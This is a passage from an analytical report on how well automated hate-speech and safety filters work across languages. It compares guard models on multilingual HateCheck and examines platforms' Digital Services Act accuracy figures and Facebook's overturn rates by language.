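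Translation errors can do more harm in incoming messages than in training data. If a translation softens a live insult, the filter can miss it, whereas one softened training example does little harm if thousands of others are accurate, and developers can check examples before using them. HaloGuard's developers observed a tendency towards polite, standard language in translation out of English, and the same tendency would be more dangerous when translating live messages into English. Translation can also cause false positives, for example by adding an insult that was not in the original.

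Dialect and informal spelling make such errors more likely. An Arabic translation system trained mostly on news may mistranslate Egyptian Arabic, and it may not recognise Arabizi at all. The locally written RTP-LX prompts would be a demanding test of the approach, because their writers had to choose expressions that are hard to translate into English.

A general chat model used as the translator may also answer a harmful message with a polite refusal, and a classifier that receives the refusal instead of a translation will probably label it safe. Bell and colleagues found that language models trained further for translation refused less often, but this training could make toxicity detection less accurate in low-resource languages.

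Translation also adds a delay, because a translation system has to generate the whole message in English first, while a guard can decide after generating one label. The translated prompts in HaloGuard's training data had a median length of 51 tokens and a maximum of 553. The delay is more noticeable when a chatbot displays its answer as it writes. A translation of an unfinished Turkish sentence may also miss a negation because the negative suffix has not appeared yet.

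An operator could limit the delay by translating only the messages a multilingual guard is uncertain about. SingGuard similarly writes out its reasoning only for uncertain cases, which cuts the average time per text from 7.3 seconds to 0.67 and lowers F1 on text prompts by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Translation would offer as good a compromise only if the guard is uncertain when it misunderstands a word, because a guard that confidently labels an unfamiliar Finnish insult as safe would never send it for translation.

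## The same tests across languages, and the error rates platforms report

A comparison between languages is fair only if the tests are about equally hard in each. Developers often translate an English test, but machine translation tends to produce polished, standard wording. HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in English in 2021, sorts its short sentences by what they do, such as attacking a group of people, denying hatred of that group, or quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. Multilingual HateCheck (2022) has similar categories in ten more languages, and native-speaking experts wrote or checked its sentences.

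Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five filters on both tests. Of the four main languages, only Arabic appears, but Polish can partly stand in for Russian because both are Slavic languages with fusional case endings.

### Five filters in eleven languages

The simplest filter uses HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive words in more than fifty languages, built semi-automatically by translating an Italian list. The researchers removed very common words, such as English *people*, from the lexicon and flagged any sentence that contained a remaining entry. The second filter is a TextDetox classifier based on XLM-R. The other three are guard models: two versions of Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard (7 billion).

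Each language has 882 to 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, for example because they contain profanity or mention a minority. It also has 138 to 145 sentences of implicit hate, which express hatred without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The guard models are slower, so in most languages they received only a sample of about 418 harmless sentences.

In the table, the first number is the percentage of harmless sentences that the filter flagged, and the second is the percentage of implicit hate that it missed.

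| Language | HurtLex list | XLM-R classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 51.8 / 42.1 | 41.3 / 15.0 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| Mandarin | 41.5 / 54.3 | 61.8 / 18.6 | 40.0 / 27.9 | 23.0 / 24.3 | 61.2 / 5.7 |
| German | 30.6 / 83.4 | 51.8 / 40.0 | 49.9 / 33.1 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 65.4 / 5.5 |
| French | 21.1 / 73.6 | 41.9 / 54.3 | 42.0 / 25.0 | 30.3 / 12.1 | 63.0 / 5.0 |
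| Polish | 13.6 / 85.0 | 40.7 / 45.7 | 43.5 / 42.1 | 31.1 / 18.6 | 63.9 / 2.9 |
| Arabic | 4.3 / 100 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi, in Latin letters | 0.0 / 100 | 57.7 / 18.6 | 22.7 / 72.1 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

No filter kept both error rates below 20% in any of the eleven languages. PolyGuard missed almost no implicit hate in English, but it flagged 61% of the harmless sentences. For Qwen3Guard, these results count only the "unsafe" label as a flag. If "controversial" counted too, its smaller version would flag 68% of the harmless sentences in Hindi and 78–85% in the other languages.

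Both rates depend on the threshold, so the researchers also calculated the AUC. The HurtLex list and human annotators give only a yes or a no, so the equivalent measure for them is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of harmless sentences passed. In English, the HurtLex list caught 39.3% and passed 47.3%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

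| Filter | English | Mandarin | German | French | Polish | Arabic | Hindi, in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HurtLex list | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| XLM-R classifier | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
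| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The filters did reliably worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of filter and language. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French, where the annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful.

All three researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which develops software for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. Harding co-founded the company, and Kingston advises it. They argue that filters should judge what a message does rather than which words it contains, which is also Tuteliq's approach. However, they didn't test any Tuteliq product, and they published each filter's output for every sentence, so others can check the figures.

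The tests have limits too. Röttger and colleagues generated many of the sentences from templates, and each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate, so 140 sentences give far fewer than 140 independent results. The sentences in different languages are not translations of one another, so some languages may have harder ones. HateCheck has been public since 2021 and may have been in the models' training data. Developers designed the guards to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech in general.

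### Why the HurtLex list flags so little in Polish and Arabic

HurtLex lists words in their dictionary forms (lemmas), and Sabadin and colleagues describe matching these against the words of each sentence without lemmatizing the sentence first. Polish nouns have seven cases in both singular and plural, so this method should miss many of their uses. Missed word forms would explain why it flagged 52.7% of harmless sentences in English but only 13.6% in Polish and 4.3% in Arabic.

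A shorter or worse list would produce the same drop. French nouns have about as few forms as English ones, yet the list flagged only 21.1% of the French sentences. Something other than noun inflection must therefore explain much of the difference. Translation from Italian probably left some languages with fewer useful entries than others. Rerunning the list on lemmatised sentences would show how much of the Polish and Arabic gap comes from word forms.

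The rates for missed hate are even weaker evidence about word forms. The implicit hate deliberately contains none of the slurs and insults that a blocklist is meant to catch. The list caught some of it only because HurtLex includes words for groups of people, such as the Chinese word for "disabled people", and those same words caused many of the false positives. Missing a word form therefore does almost no harm to the list's results in this test and prevents some false positives, which may be why its balanced accuracy is higher in Polish (0.51) than in English (0.43). HateCheck also contains openly hateful sentences with slurs and profanity. Those would better test whether inflection hides listed words, but the researchers did not use them here.

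### Separating morphology, script and training data

The guard models provide better evidence. Polish and German both use the Latin alphabet, but Polish inflects its nouns far more. The two larger guards, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard, scored 0.77 and 0.79 in Polish and 0.78 and 0.77 in German. Qwen3Guard 8B missed slightly more implicit hate in Polish than in German, and PolyGuard missed slightly less. With so few templates, the test could fail to detect a real difference of a few points, but it would have detected a large penalty for rich inflection.

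A different script does not by itself cause poor performance either. The two larger guards scored 0.80 and 0.77 in Mandarin, which hardly inflects its words.

The two larger guards scored only 0.59 on Arabic, which is harder to explain because Arabic has plenty of text online and is one of PolyGuard's 17 training languages. Native speakers scored 0.86, about the same as in Mandarin, so the sentences were not unusually confusing for people. Arabic differs from Polish in several ways, including its clitics, broken plurals and missing vowel marks, and the test cannot separate the effects of these from one another or from gaps in the training data. PolyGuard's training relied partly on machine translation, which may have given the model little experience of how Arabic speakers actually express hatred.

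For Hindi, the script is the most likely problem. Multilingual HateCheck uses Latin letters for Hindi, as many people do online, but HurtLex lists Hindi words in the Devanagari script, so the list matched nothing. The three guards also missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. The test has no Devanagari version for comparison, but in Kabir and colleagues' Bangla experiment, writing the same words in Latin letters nearly doubled PolyGuard's miss rate. The XLM-R classifier missed only 18.6% of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi, which shows that the problem depends on the model. Its AUC was still only 0.64, because it also flagged most of the harmless sentences.

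Larger models did not solve the problem in Arabic or Hindi. The average AUC across the other nine languages rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The larger model missed 63.4% of implicit hate in Arabic, compared with 49.7% for the smaller one, mainly because it flagged less content overall.

The XLM-R classifier also shows the effect of using one threshold for every language. Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so with a threshold of 0.5 it missed 54% of the implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese, and flagged 42% of harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese. Across the eleven languages, the two error rates had a rank correlation of −0.73, meaning that languages with more false positives tended to have fewer misses. Portuguese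 and French have similar grammar, so the difference between them is a problem of calibration rather than word forms.

### How chance widens a gap

Researchers often report the difference between a filter's best and worst language. Some difference will appear even if the filter works equally well in all of them. Suppose the true miss rate is 10% in every language and the test has 100 harmful texts per language. The standard deviation of each measured rate is then

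√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

The highest and lowest of ten such rates differ on average by about 3.1 standard deviations, or 9.2 percentage points. A reader could easily take that gap as evidence that the filter fails speakers of the worst-scoring language. The simulated gaps below all assume a true error rate of 10%.

| Languages compared | 100 texts per language | 400 texts | 800 texts |
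|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The gap is wider still when the true rate is nearer 50%. If a test covered 30 languages, as MuTox does, and had 100 toxic recordings in each, a filter with a true recall of 50% in every language would typically score about 20 points higher in its best language than in its worst.

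Bootstrapping, the usual way to put a margin of error on such a gap, works badly here because the highest rate minus the lowest can never be negative. The method recalculates the gap on many random resamples of the data. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, the 95% interval never included a true gap of zero and included a true gap of 10 points only 64–76% of the time.

They recommend instead shuffling the results among the languages, recording the gap after each shuffle, and comparing the real gap with the shuffled ones. For HateCheck they shuffled whole templates, because a filter tends to treat sentences from the same template alike. The table gives each gap in percentage points, followed by the gap expected by chance.

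| Filter | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed | Implicit hate missed, without Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| HurtLex list | 52.7 (8.5) | 45.7 (19.7) | – |
| XLM-R classifier | 22.6 (10.1) | 35.7 (23.3) | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 11.2 (11.6) | 68.6 (23.5) | 54.9 (20.1) |
| PolyGuard | 12.3 (12.6) | 39.3 (12.7) | 15.1 (8.4) |

The two larger guards' false-positive rates vary no more between languages than they would by chance. Their miss rates vary much more, even excluding Hindi. An operator who looked only at false positives would conclude that these guards work equally well in all languages and that the HurtLex list works best for Hindi speakers.

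### What the Digital Services Act requires

Laboratory tests may not reflect how filters perform on a platform, where operators combine several systems and people review some of the decisions. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must break down the accuracy indicators by official language. The 24 official languages include Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian, which are morphologically rich, but not Turkish, Russian or Arabic.

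The largest platforms report twice a year, and a common format took effect in July 2025. The first reports in that format were due in February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). Platforms now have to report accuracy, precision and recall and explain how they calculated them. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that the rules still do not define what platforms should calculate accuracy from, and do not require them to commit to a target in advance.

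A platform could have people recheck a random sample of removed posts, which gives a real estimate of precision but costs money, especially in small languages. It could also count how many decisions it reversed after complaints. That costs almost nothing, but the result depends on how many users complain and how willing the platform is to admit a mistake, so a platform that rejected more complaints would appear more accurate.

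### Facebook's figures by language

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025, before the common format took effect, and gives an "automation overturn rate" for each of the 24 languages. The rate is the share of automatically removed content that Facebook restored by the end of July.

| Language | Overturn rate |
|---|---|
| Finnish | 13.3% |
| Hungarian | 14.3% |
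| Estonian | 6.4% |
| English | 10.7% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| Czech | 16.6% |
| Slovak | 9.8% |
| German | 18.5% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Maltese (the highest) | 24.7% |
| Slovenian (the lowest) | 5.9% |

The rates do not match how morphologically rich the languages are. Finnish and Estonian are closely related, yet the Finnish rate is twice the Estonian one. Czech and Slovak are even more alike, and their rates also differ widely. Italian and Spanish, whose nouns have few forms, have some of the highest rates.

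Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because the overturn rate covers only content that Facebook removed. A filter that missed most inflected forms of a slur would remove few posts, so Facebook would have few to restore. A low rate in Estonian could mean that Facebook's filters are accurate there or that they rarely act on harmful posts that are hard to judge.

Overturn rates also depend on users' behaviour. If 20% of automatic removals are wrong in both Finnish and Estonian, but Finnish users get half of those posts restored and Estonian users get a quarter restored, the overturn rates will be 10% and 5%. Meta acknowledges that it does not restore every wrongly removed post and that not every restored post was removed by mistake. The report also omits the number of posts behind each rate, so chance could strongly affect the rate for a small language such as Maltese.

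Most of the removed content has little to do with the word filters that inflection might defeat. In the EU, Facebook automatically removed 19.3 million posts and other items of ordinary user content in those six months, and 56% of them were spam. Bullying, hateful conduct, and violence and incitement together made up only 3.8%. The share of complaints that succeeded also varied by type of content. For example, it was 12% for hateful conduct and 55% for nudity and sexual activity, so two languages could have different overturn rates simply because Facebook removed more nudity in one and more hateful conduct in the other.

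Meta's own measures differ. The overturn rate for Facebook and Instagram combined was 4.1%, lower than the Facebook rate for any single language, presumably because it also covers Instagram and content without language. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives a global "enforcement precision" of about 91% for Facebook at the end of June 2026, implying that about 9% of its enforcement decisions were wrong. These figures cover different regions, periods and kinds of decision, so they cannot show whether accuracy improved.

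### The first reports in the common format

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports of eight platforms for July to December 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The paper lists LinkedIn as covering 22 languages in one passage and as reporting by country in another.

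Figures by country cannot replace figures by language. Those for Finland, for example, would combine posts in Finnish, Swedish and English. Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of its content. Even a platform that does may struggle to identify the language of short posts. Checkstep, which sells moderation software, gives the example of *Schmuck*, which means "jewellery" in German but is also an insult of Yiddish origin.

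The overall figures look impressive but are hard to compare. If a platform calculated accuracy, precision and recall from the same set of decisions, they also determine what share of the content in that set broke the rules. For every violation a filter catches, it makes 1/precision − 1 false flags and misses 1/recall − 1 violations. Dividing the sum of these errors by 1 − accuracy gives the total number of items per violation caught. For Pinterest, this is 0.117 / 0.08, or 1.46 items. Since recall is 0.93, these include 1/0.93, or 1.08, violations, which is 74% of the total. The last column below gives this share for each platform, allowing for rounding.

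| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
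| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

The platforms evidently measured different things. Facebook's figures fit a sample in which nearly everything is harmless, and TikTok's fit one in which nearly everything breaks the rules, such as posts that its systems had already flagged. Recall calculated from such flagged posts would be far too high, because the sample would omit most of the posts that the systems missed. The official template may encourage this by specifying recall "for automatically removed content", although recall also depends on violating content that a platform did not remove.

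Snapchat's reported precision, recall and accuracy cannot all come from the same decisions. Precision of 94% and recall of 95% would mean accuracy of at least 89%, which is higher than Snapchat reports. Snapchat may have averaged results from different systems or countries.

YouTube's figures are another example of how high accuracy can hide missed violations when violations are rare. If the figures come from one set of decisions, YouTube's automated systems were 98.9% accurate but caught only about one violation in 670. Facebook's recall of 52% means that its systems missed nearly half of the violations. Recall by language and type of harm would be the most useful figure for judging whether word forms matter, if platforms measured it on random samples of all posts.

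### A test that would isolate word forms

Platforms' error rates will always reflect other causes besides word forms, so isolating the effect of morphology requires an experiment. A researcher would put the same harmful word into sentences that mean nearly the same thing but require different forms of it. Finnish and Turkish make this fairly easy, because verbs with similar meanings can require a noun to be in different cases.

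| Language | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish | *rakastan katua*, "I love the street" | *pidän kadusta*, "I like the street" |
| Turkish | *kitabı seviyorum*, "I love the book" | *kitaptan hoşlanıyorum*, "I like the book" |

The researcher would continue through the rest of the paradigm. Each harmful sentence would need a harmless counterpart with the same word form, so that a filter could not score well by flagging every unfamiliar form.

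A filter may miss a rare form simply because its training text contains few examples. To control for this, a researcher could compare a rare form of a common word with the dictionary form of a rarer word that occurs equally often in that text. The rarer forms of *auto*, for example, average about 96 occurrences each in Nikolaev and Bermel's corpus. If a filter missed them more often than it missed dictionary forms that are just as rare, rarity could not explain the difference.

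A statistical model could then estimate the separate effects:

log(P(miss) / P(catch)) = *a*ₗ + *b* log *f* + *c* *S* + *d* *A*

Here *f* is how often the exact form occurs in the training text, *S* is 1 if the stem changes and 0 otherwise, and *A* is the number of affixes and clitics. The term *a*ₗ accounts for anything that affects a whole language equally, such as its script or a general lack of data. If *c* and *d* were close to zero, word forms would matter only because many are rare.

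That would still be an effect of morphology, since a rich paradigm divides a word's uses among many forms and makes each one rarer. The researcher should therefore also run the comparison with the lemma's total frequency held constant instead of each form's. The difference between the two results would show how much of the problem more training text could solve.

Comparing forms within one language automatically holds the script and the amount of data constant. To hold the amount of data constant between Finnish and English, a researcher would have to train the same model on translations of the same texts and give it the same number of labelled examples in each language. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) distinguishes a shortage of training text from a shortage of safety tests, and a language can have one without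 the other.

The experiment would be large but manageable. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10-point difference takes about 200 sentences per group when the usual error rate is 10%. Testing a Finnish noun's 26 case and number combinations separately would require 5,200 harmful sentences and as many harmless ones. Grouping the forms by frequency and by whether the stem changes would reduce that considerably.

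There is little material to build on. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed safety datasets and found Indo-European languages in 85% of them. Turkic languages, such as Turkish, and Uralic languages, such as Finnish, each appeared in fewer than 11%.

Several studies have controlled some of these factors, but none has controlled all of them. Altıntaş and colleagues changed word forms while keeping the questions the same, but their questions were not about safety. Toraman and colleagues trained otherwise similar hate-speech classifiers with different tokenizers but did not compare dictionary forms with rarer ones. The annotators who checked the Toxicity-200 lists looked for missing forms, but in template sentences that require few word forms. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a safety filter with all the controls in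 place.
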